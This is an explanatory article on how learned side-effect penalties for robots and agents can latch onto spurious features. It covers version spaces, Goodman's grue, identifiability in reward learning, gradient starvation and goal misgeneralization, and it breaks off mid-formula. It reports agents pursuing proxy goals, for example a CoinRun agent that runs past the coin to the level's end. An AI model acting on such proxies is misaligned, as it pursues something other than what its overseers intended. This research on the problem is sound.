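# Spurious features and abstraction in learned side-effect penalties

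## What a learned side-effect penalty is

A learned side-effect penalty is the part of a robot's or software agent's objective that discourages it from disturbing things unrelated to its task. Designers fit the penalty to human feedback, such as reprimands or demonstrations of the right way to do a job, because they cannot list in advance everything people would mind. This feedback is usually limited and can fit several explanations of what the person minded. If an owner scolds a robot for breaking a guest's blue vase, the robot might learn to avoid fragile things, guests' things, or blue things.

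### Agents, rewards and the vase

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from numerical scores. The program, or the robot it controls, is the *agent*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of the situation that includes its own position and the things around it. It takes an *action*, such as moving one square to the left, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good that action was in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A side effect that the designer forgot to score does not lower that total.

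A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for and that someone may object to. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

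The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two side effects that robot vacuum cleaners have caused in homes. One in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the machines had reached homes in Asia.

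### The combined objective

The usual remedy leaves the task reward alone and adds a second term. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, write the whole reward as

R(s,a) = θ1·R_T(s,a) + θ2·R_N(s,a)

Here s is the state, a the action, R_T the task reward and R_N the learned penalty. θ1 and θ2 are fixed positive numbers that weight the two terms. Because the terms sum to a reward, R_N is zero where it predicts no objection and negative where it predicts one, and a "larger" penalty is more negative. Published penalties can have the opposite sign. Anand and Saisubramanian minimize costs in their experiments, so their penalties are 0, +5 and +10 for no, mild and severe side effects. As rewards, these would be 0, −5 and −10.

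One of those experiments puts a simulated robot on a grid with vases between it and its goal. Each move has a reward of −1, both weights equal 1, and breaking a vase counts as mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor. If we assume a clear way round exists and ignore the moves that fail by chance, a detour is worth taking when it adds at most nine moves to avoid a vase on a hard floor, or at most four to avoid one on carpet. Halving θ2 lowers these limits to four moves for a hard floor and two for carpet.

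The program learns the penalty from a person's reactions to some of the robot's actions, such as approving or correcting them. In these experiments, the person is simulated. The program turns each reaction into a label of acceptable, mild or severe, then trains a classifier to predict labels for states and actions that received no feedback. The classifier here is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Finally, the program converts the labels into numerical penalties and computes a new policy.

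Spurious features can enter when the classifier generalizes from the labels. This could not happen in the vase experiment because the classifier received only two features, the presence of a vase and the presence of carpet, which together determined the right answer. The robot's coordinates were part of the state, but the classifier did not use them. Good results in that experiment are therefore evidence about how to use a limited number of questions, but provide very little evidence about whether a penalty would rely on the wrong property if one were available.

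Both terms of the sum are necessary. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties that a program can check automatically, reports that training on a penalty with no task reward brought task success to zero in every run. Those penalties weren't learned from people, but the same reasoning applies to learned ones, because an agent that can only lose reward does best by doing nothing. Balancing the terms is harder. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that too small a weight on the penalty fails to prevent side effects and too large a weight stops the agent from doing its job. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, avoid the weighted sum because minutes of delay and a dirty rug have no common unit. They put the task first and let the agent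 give up at most a set amount of task reward, the "slack", to reduce side effects.

A penalty of the form R_N(s,a) is also inherently limited because it penalizes an action at the moment the agent takes it. Both of these learned-penalty papers cover only immediate effects, which excludes cases such as a robot leaving the front door open and the wind later blowing over a vase.

### Measured change and learned objections

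Some side-effect penalties use no human feedback. They compare the current state with a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and penalize the difference by a fixed formula. The agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d the size of the deviation and β a weight. In *relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, d is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. *Attainable utility preservation*, the method of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding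 Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended it to larger simulated worlds with randomly generated goals. Neither formula requires people to specify that vases matter. A learned penalty does require people to react to particular cases, but it can then treat two equally large changes differently because people do.

That matters because not every change is bad. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and Krakovna and colleagues handle this by setting β so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. But no choice of β helps when a harmful change is smaller than a harmless one. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste released. The controller will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Lowering β risks the toxic release, while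 raising it too far shuts the plant down.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows the same weakness in a small experiment with a running agent. A toy train stops unless the robot puts in a fresh battery. When the task reward covered only reaching a door, a relative-reachability penalty and a simpler deviation penalty both penalized using up the battery, so the train ran out of power. The paper's own method, which infers preferences from the state in which a simulated occupant, Alice, has left the room, kept the train going. But it also inferred that Alice did not want batteries, because a dislike of batteries explains one missing battery and a running train almost as well as a wish for a working train does.

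### One reprimand, five attributes

The same ambiguity arises in a household. A robot knocks a guest's fragile blue vase off a table, and its owner tells it off. Another time, it knocks over the owner's red rubber ball on the floor, which shares none of the vase's five attributes, and the owner says this is fine. Later, the robot's shortest route across the room runs through a clear glass bowl on the floor that belongs to the household. The bowl is fragile but has none of the vase's other four attributes, so the earlier feedback doesn't determine whether the robot should go round it.

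If the owner objected to breakage, the penalty should cover the bowl. It should not if the owner objected to interference with a guest's belongings, blue things, things on tables or vases. Each of these five attributes was present in the bad case and absent in the harmless one, so each fits everything the owner has said, as do many combinations of them. Most people would guess fragility, because they know that glass breaks and that people mind when it does. A penalty fitted from scratch to two labelled cases doesn't include that knowledge.

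The *intended property* is whatever the person objects to. A *spurious feature* correlates with the intended property in the training examples but is not the reason for the objection. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the person as much as on the object. If the owner worries about breakage, the guest's ownership of the vase is spurious, but if the owner worries about guests, the vase's fragility is spurious. *Shortcut learning* occurs when a trained model relies on a spurious feature because that feature predicts the training labels well.

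Whether a shortcut does damage depends on where the robot goes next. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. *Generalization* is how well the penalty performs on cases beyond the examples. If every fragile object in the training rooms is blue and nothing else is, a penalty on blue and a penalty on fragility agree on every case, including new cases from the same rooms. They disagree only when an object, like the glass bowl, has one feature without the other. A case study in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar problem in reward design. A reward function for a robot arm worked well in two training environments, but many rewards consistent with that behaviour led to very different movements in two test environments.

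A learned penalty can make two kinds of error. A *missed penalty* leaves an objectionable effect unpenalized, and a *false penalty* penalizes a harmless one. A single spurious feature can cause both. For example, if the owner minds breakage but the robot has learned to avoid blue, the robot will go straight through a glass bowl that isn't blue (a missed penalty) and steer around a blue plastic cup (a false penalty).

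A learned penalty can also miss a side effect when no spurious feature is involved. In another of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the vase stood far from any sensible route Alice might have taken, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence of what she wanted. The method therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its own goal.

### Why a false penalty can go unnoticed

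If a robot leaves broken glass on the floor because the penalty didn't cover it, somebody complains. But when a robot is penalized for something harmless, it may still reach its goal by a slightly longer route, which the owner has no reason to object to and may not even recognize as a detour.

Some ways of collecting feedback make this worse. In the corrections format that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested in 2022, a person watches the robot and stops it when it does something unacceptable, and every action the person doesn't stop counts as acceptable. The person lets the robot steer around the blue cup, and because the robot never touches the cup, it never gets the feedback that would show touching it is acceptable.

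Learning theorists study a simplified form of the problem called "apple tasting", because one finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. In the formal version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For the robot, 1 means "harmless, carry on" and 0 means "keep away", so when it wrongly predicts 0, it doesn't see the label that would show the mistake.

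Psychologists have found the resulting bias in simulations and in people. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell good inputs from bad ones. The network learned to separate them perfectly when it received feedback on every trial, but when it received feedback only after it "approached" an input, it kept classifying several good inputs as bad. In a redesigned network, a bias towards approaching inputs removed the asymmetry. To use the same remedy, a household robot would have to knock things over to learn whether people mind.

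The closest match to the blue vase is an experiment by Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, because its items have several features. Each item had four yes-or-no features and was bad only if it had two particular ones together. A simulated learner that got feedback only on the items it approached, and that could shift its attention between features, tended to fix on one of the two and keep avoiding everything that had it, including harmless items. The bias did not develop when the same learner got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen items, so a shortage of information was not the cause. The bias also did not persist when the learner could not narrow its attention.

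Rich and Gureckis then gave 101 people a similar task with cartoon bees, some of which stung. In a later test, people who had learned only from the hives they tried chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who had also learned what was in the hives they avoided. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely.

These learners learned from their own gains and losses, whereas a robot learns its penalty from someone else's reactions, so the parallel is only an analogy. It should hold best for feedback that depends on what the robot happens to do, such as corrections, and less well for the approval format of Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the robot asks the person about randomly drawn pairs of states and actions. The robot can then ask about knocking over the blue cup even though it would never go near the cup.

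## Listing the properties that fit the same few examples

Before training a penalty, a designer can list the rules that would explain the feedback so far and check where they differ. In the running example, the owner minded about the vase but not the ball. The vase has five attributes that the ball lacks: it is a vase, it is fragile, it is blue, it belongs to a guest, and it is on a table.

### Fifty-seven rules and two examples

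Some candidate rules use a single attribute, such as "penalize if fragile". Others require several attributes at once, such as "penalize if fragile and a guest's". Together these make 2⁵ − 1 = 31 rules, one for each non-empty selection from the five attributes. A second list of 31 rules applies if any of the selected attributes is present, such as "penalize if fragile or a guest's". The five single-attribute rules are in both lists, so there are 31 + 31 − 5 = 57 distinct rules. The two examples rule out none of them, because every rule penalizes knocking over the vase, which has all five attributes, and none penalizes knocking over the ball, which has none of the attributes.

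Sixteen of the 57 rules penalize breaking the household's clear glass bowl, which is fragile but has none of the other attributes. These are "fragile" alone and the 15 "or" rules that combine fragility with something else. The other 41 let the robot drive through the bowl. We can't take 16 in 57 as the chance that the owner would mind, because that would make "blue or on a table" as plausible as "fragile".

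The list grows quickly, since n attributes give 2(2ⁿ − 1) − n rules and ten give 2,036. Attributes that the two cases share also belong on the list. If both accidents happened in the living room, the room alone can't explain why the owner minded only one of them, but "penalize if fragile and in the living room" fits both examples. Combining the room with each of the "and" rules adds 31 rules, bringing the total to 88, and none of the 31 would penalize breakages in the kitchen. A designer will also overlook some attributes, such as the time of day or the noise of the crash, so any such count understates the ambiguity.

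The ambiguity is worse if every possible rule is allowed. Five yes-or-no attributes can occur in 32 combinations, and a rule can penalize or permit each one, which gives 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. The two examples settle two combinations and leave 2³⁰ rules, or about 1.1 billion. Exactly half of these penalize breaking the bowl, so a learner with no preference among them would have learned nothing about whether to penalize it.

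### Why more of the same data does not help

The *version space* is the set of rules that a learner can represent and that still fit the data. Each new labelled example removes the rules that get it wrong. If the owner objects to the robot breaking the bowl, 16 of the 57 rules remain. If the owner then doesn't mind a blue plastic cup on the floor, whose only attribute is blue, eight remain. All eight penalize breaking fragile things, but seven of them also penalize something else.

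New examples help only if they separate attributes that previously occurred together. A thousand more fragile blue guests' vases on tables, and a thousand more red rubber balls, would leave all 57 rules in place. Now suppose that more varied examples have ruled out ownership, location and type of object, but fragile and blue still always go together in the training rooms. Four rules remain, and only a later arrival such as a clear bowl or a blue plastic cup can separate them:

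| Rule | Blue glass vase | Clear glass bowl | Blue plastic cup | Red rubber ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Penalty | Penalty | None | None |
| Blue | Penalty | None | Penalty | None |
| Fragile and blue | Penalty | None | None | None |
| Fragile or blue | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | None |

Several penalties fit the available data equally well, so no learner can tell from the data which is right. This problem is called *non-identifiability*. Collecting more data from the same rooms reduces errors due to chance, but it can't fix this problem.

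The learner will still produce a penalty, and which one it chooses depends on its *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some rules over others. Suppose the training labels give the vase a penalty of 10 and the ball 0, and the learner adds up a weight for each attribute an object has. Any five weights that sum to 10 fit. A common fitting method chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each attribute a weight of 2. The bowl then has a penalty of 2, so if each move carries a penalty of 1, the robot will take at most one extra move to avoid the bowl.

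A random forest, the type of classifier in Anand and Saisubramanian's vase experiment, could treat the bowl differently. Each decision tree needs only one of the five attributes to separate the vases from the balls. If the trees break ties at random, about a fifth of them will use fragility, so the majority will vote that breaking the bowl is harmless. Neural networks rely on some features more than others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape tended to matter more than colour.

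### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in 1955, in a form that doesn't depend on having few examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with a researcher who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the researcher has examined is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be blue, while the second predicts that it will be green.

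A penalty can have the same structure, such as "in the training rooms, penalize breaking fragile things; everywhere else, penalize touching blue things". No amount of feedback from the training rooms counts against this rule. Few designers would put it on their list, but the feedback can't justify leaving it out.

Which rule looks simpler depends on the vocabulary. Goodman makes this point in reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He uses a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time.

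A penalty's vocabulary is its set of input features. Suppose a program receives the inputs "fragile" and "matched", where "matched" means that an object is either both fragile and blue or neither. The program gets fragility directly and can work out whether the object is blue by combining the two inputs. If the inputs are "blue" and "matched" instead, it gets blueness directly and has to work out fragility. Both pairs contain the same information, but they can lead to different penalties. If fragile and blue always went together in training, a learner that prefers rules with one input would penalize breaking fragile things when given the first pair and touching blue things when given the second.

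Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose correctly. A penalty trained from scratch has no such history, so its designer has to supply the preference, for example by choosing the features.

### The size principle

Bayesian learning makes the preference explicit. The learner gives each rule a *prior*, the probability it assigns before seeing any examples, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting the observed examples if the rule were right. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used this approach to explain how people learn a category from a few positive examples. Eight people saw numbers that a hidden computer program would accept, then rated how likely it was to accept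 other numbers up to 100. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly settled on multiples of ten, although multiples of five and even numbers fit too.

The explanation rests on the *size principle*. If someone draws examples at random from a category of size |h|, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability 1/|h|ⁿ. Between 1 and 100 there are 10 multiples of ten, 20 multiples of five and 50 even numbers. Four examples that are all multiples of ten therefore favour that category over multiples of five by 2⁴ = 16 to 1, and over even numbers by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. Four numbers drawn at random from the even numbers would rarely all be multiples of ten.

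The prior is still necessary. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is an even smaller category that fits the examples, and it would be the most probable rule if its prior were not so low. Tenenbaum's full model, which averages over all the rules weighted by their probability, matched people's ratings closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). A version that always chose the narrowest rule matched them much less well (R² = 0.47).

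For a side-effect penalty, the size principle favours narrow rules. Suppose a house contains 100 fragile things, ten of which belong to guests, and the owner has scolded the robot for breaking three things, all of them guests'. If these three are a random sample of everything the owner minds the robot breaking, they are (100/10)³ = 1,000 times as likely under the rule "fragile and a guest's" as under the rule "fragile". Even if the designer initially thought the broader rule 50 times as likely, the narrower one would end up 20 times as likely. The robot would then drive through the household's own glass bowl, because the narrower rule doesn't penalise breaking it.

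But a robot's accidents are not a random sample of the things its owner minds it breaking. If the robot spent the week cleaning the guest room, most of what it broke would belong to guests, whichever rule is correct. The owner reacts only to what the robot happens to hit, and both rules predict those reactions equally well, so the three reprimands should leave the odds at 50 to 1 in favour of the broader rule. A learner that applied the size principle anyway would overstate the case for the narrow rule by a factor of 1,000, which makes missed penalties more likely.

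The size principle is more reasonable when a person picks examples to illustrate a category. Xu and Tenenbaum reported that people generalize more narrowly from an example when a knowledgeable teacher presents it. Lewis and Frank found the same effect, though smaller, when they repeated the study in five experiments. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the experimenter made the random sampling explicit, though not consistently. These results are about human learners. The designer of a penalty can choose the likelihood to match how the feedback was produced.

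### Ambiguity in learned rewards

The same problem affects programs that infer numerical rewards from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function by observing someone act, usually on the assumption that the person acts optimally. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward R fits a policy π exactly when, for every action a,

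(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, following the policy is at least as good as taking action a once and then returning to the policy. Many rewards usually satisfy this condition. A reward of zero in every state always does, because it makes every policy optimal.

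A known task reward removes only some of the ambiguity in a penalty. Suppose the owner takes three extra steps to walk around the vase, each step costs 1, and the penalty is again the sum of five attribute weights. The weights must then sum to at least 3. This excludes a penalty of zero but doesn't show how large the penalty is or which attribute it belongs to.

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is only a matter of units, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes the best policy in their setting. Scaling only the penalty can change the best policy. For example, if the penalty for breaking a vase doubles from 10 to 20 while the task reward stays fixed, the longest worthwhile detour grows from nine moves to 19.

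*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on one of those paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only four, it must value y.

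They also ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For each of 100 random mazes, they tried to recover these values from behaviour in that maze alone, using several settings of a standard method. Even the best combination of maze and settings had an average error of more than 5 on its worst square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also show that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For a class of problems in which the person acts partly at random, they prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For the household robot, that means watching how the owner treats clear bowls and blue cups, because more blue vases would not resolve it.

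*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the analysis to other kinds of feedback. It treats feedback as a function f of the true reward R*. Even with unlimited data, a learner can only find some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The reward is *partially identifiable* if several rewards meet this condition. The ambiguity is harmless if all of these rewards give the same g, where g is whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy.

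Watching someone who acts optimally reveals very little about the rewards in states they never visit. Asking someone to compare short stretches of behaviour can reveal much more. If people make more mistakes when two stretches are close in value, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the values are. Under one standard model of such mistakes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition possible in the training environment. Perfectly accurate comparisons would reveal less, because they show only which stretch is better. Neither kind of comparison determines the reward for transitions that can't happen in training, such as breaking a clear bowl in a house that has none.

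A learned penalty can be wrong even about a familiar object if actions have different consequences in a new environment. Suppose that brushing past a table knocks a vase off one time in ten, and the expected penalty for brushing past is 1. The owner might assign a penalty of 10 to the fall alone, or a penalty of 1 to the brushing whether or not the vase falls. Both give an average of 1. In a house with a wobblier table, where the vase falls half the time, they give averages of 5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If the data determine only expected rewards, the learned reward can take any expected value wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed. A penalty of the form R_N(s,a) avoids this ambiguity, but only because it stores the average. It would still assign 1 to brushing past the wobblier table,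 which is too little if the owner minds the fall.

These theorems are about reward learning in general and assume that people produce feedback exactly as the learner's model describes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theory to learners whose model of the person is wrong.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

For a side-effect penalty, we should compute how the robot will behave in the places where it will work. Rival penalties can differ a great deal and still produce the same behaviour. If the glass bowl is in a locked cabinet, the robot will behave the same way whether or not its penalty covers bowls. The size of a penalty may not matter either. Penalties of 5 and 10 both justify a three-move detour, and they lead to different routes only if the detour is longer, for example seven moves.

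A designer can therefore work out the robot's best route under each rule still in the version space, in every setting where it will operate, and compare the routes. Only the rules that produce different behaviour need further feedback, and a well-chosen question to the owner can often separate them. Suppose the bowl is the only object in the house that has some but not all of the five attributes. One answer about the bowl is then enough. If the owner minds, 16 rules remain, and the robot would behave identically under all of them. But if the owner later buys a blue plastic cup, only eight of those 16 rules will penalize knocking it over.

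## Predicting which property a neural network will pick up

When "fragile" and "blue" fit the owner's reactions equally well, a neural network trained on those reactions will usually rely on one more than the other. A *neural network* computes its output through layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error. Which feature the network relies on more depends largely on which one reduces the loss sooner.

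### Predictive features and easy ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The experiments used generated data with two features. One gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but had a stronger signal in the input. When that signal was strong enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

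Size is one thing that makes a feature in an image more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, and the shapes' colours were the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. A network trained on images from a household robot's camera might have the same problem, because a vase's colour covers the whole vase, while the visible signs that it is fragile may be a thin rim or a highlight.

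### Gradient starvation

The first feature a network learns can also stop it from learning others. Classifiers usually minimize *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's logit (the network's output before it is converted to a probability) has size 1 − p. At the start, when p is 0.5, the gradient has size 0.5. When p reaches 0.99, it has size 0.01, so the example does little to train a second feature.

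A very small network shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds that the owner will object. "Blue" enters as +3 or −3, "fragile" enters as +1 or −1, and both weights start at zero. In training, every object is either both blue and fragile or neither. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on blue grows three times as fast as the weight on fragile. Because the blue input is also three times as large, blue contributes nine times as much to the output, and fragility supplies only a tenth of the total. A clear glass bowl is fragile but not blue, so its two inputs have opposite signs. Once the network assigns 99% probability to every training label, it gives the bowl only about a 2.5% chance of an objection.

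*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this. In an experiment with altered photographs of cats and dogs, a network learned the light intensity and failed to learn less frequent features, such as whiskers, that were still in the pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

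dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

Making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves this for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of a very wide network.

It also tests the idea on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. An ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test images, so it could learn the shapes when colour was absent.

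*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a more extreme case that Harshay Shah and colleagues found in 2020. They joined a picture of a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half alone was enough to give the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the result. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did no better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer network, a simple spurious feature eventually suppresses a more complicated true one. The spurious feature inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, as in a house where everything fragile is blue and nothing else is.

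### How the number of examples changes the choice

If the tie is imperfect, the network's choice can depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to someone trying to write down the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a rule p is

L(p) + N · (average cost per label)

L(p) is the length of the rule, and N is the number of examples. A rule that predicts well shortens the description of each label, but a complicated rule takes longer to state.

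Suppose that "fragile" takes 1,000 bits more to describe than "blue" and predicts every label, while "blue" is right 95% of the time. Encoding each label then takes about 0.29 bits more with "blue", so "fragile" gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. This takes about 12,400 examples if "blue" is right 99% of the time, and never happens if "blue" is always right.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. As the data grew, networks moved from colour to shape, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. But more data could also make things worse. When the images carried watermarks that predicted the labels better than the digits did but were harder to learn, networks relied on the digits at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when given more. A penalty trained on a handful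 of reprimands has little data, which is when networks are most likely to learn simple shortcuts. Prior training on varied images might help, because a network that already represents glass needs fewer examples to use that feature.

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Designers who start from a trained image classifier also inherit its biases. The best-known test, by Geirhos and colleagues, uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. People classify solid objects mainly by shape, but ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, classified the images by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

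Later work casts doubt on that figure. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background raised shape scores about as much as training designed to promote shape use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the original images showed. They built a test with separate, clearer images of shapes and textures. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP models, which are trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels, both preferred shape on the new test.

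A preference for shape can be a disadvantage in a side-effect penalty. If the owner objects to breakage, a network that has learned the look of glass from the vase may correctly extend the penalty to the glass bowl, while one that has learned the vase's outline may extend it to a plastic vase instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

Like the classifiers above, which were trained on labels, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can pick up the wrong property, even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end.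 The researchers called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

An agent can also hit the coin by accident on its way to the end, so a raw success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The *critic*, which estimates future reward, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic rated the other side lower.

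Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. How much variety training needs depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was at first always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over a fairly large region before the agent stopped using location.

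### Which feature of a goal an agent learns

Brown and Young studied the choice between features more systematically. Their agents saw images of 8-by-8 mazes and received +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and copies of them then trained on a second goal. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Runs with an extra, irrelevant object in the maze brought the overall total to 298.

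After training, each agent faced all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. The set included green objects and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. Training did not determine, for example, whether an agent that had learned to seek a red cross should choose a red ring or a blue cross.

The choices were nonetheless orderly. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, a rating used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For each agent, they fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time, averaged over all 298 agents and excluding near-ties.

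On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, because the agent could already find the new goal partly by its colour.

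### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change w.

The method describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and gives it the value

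v = φ · Sw

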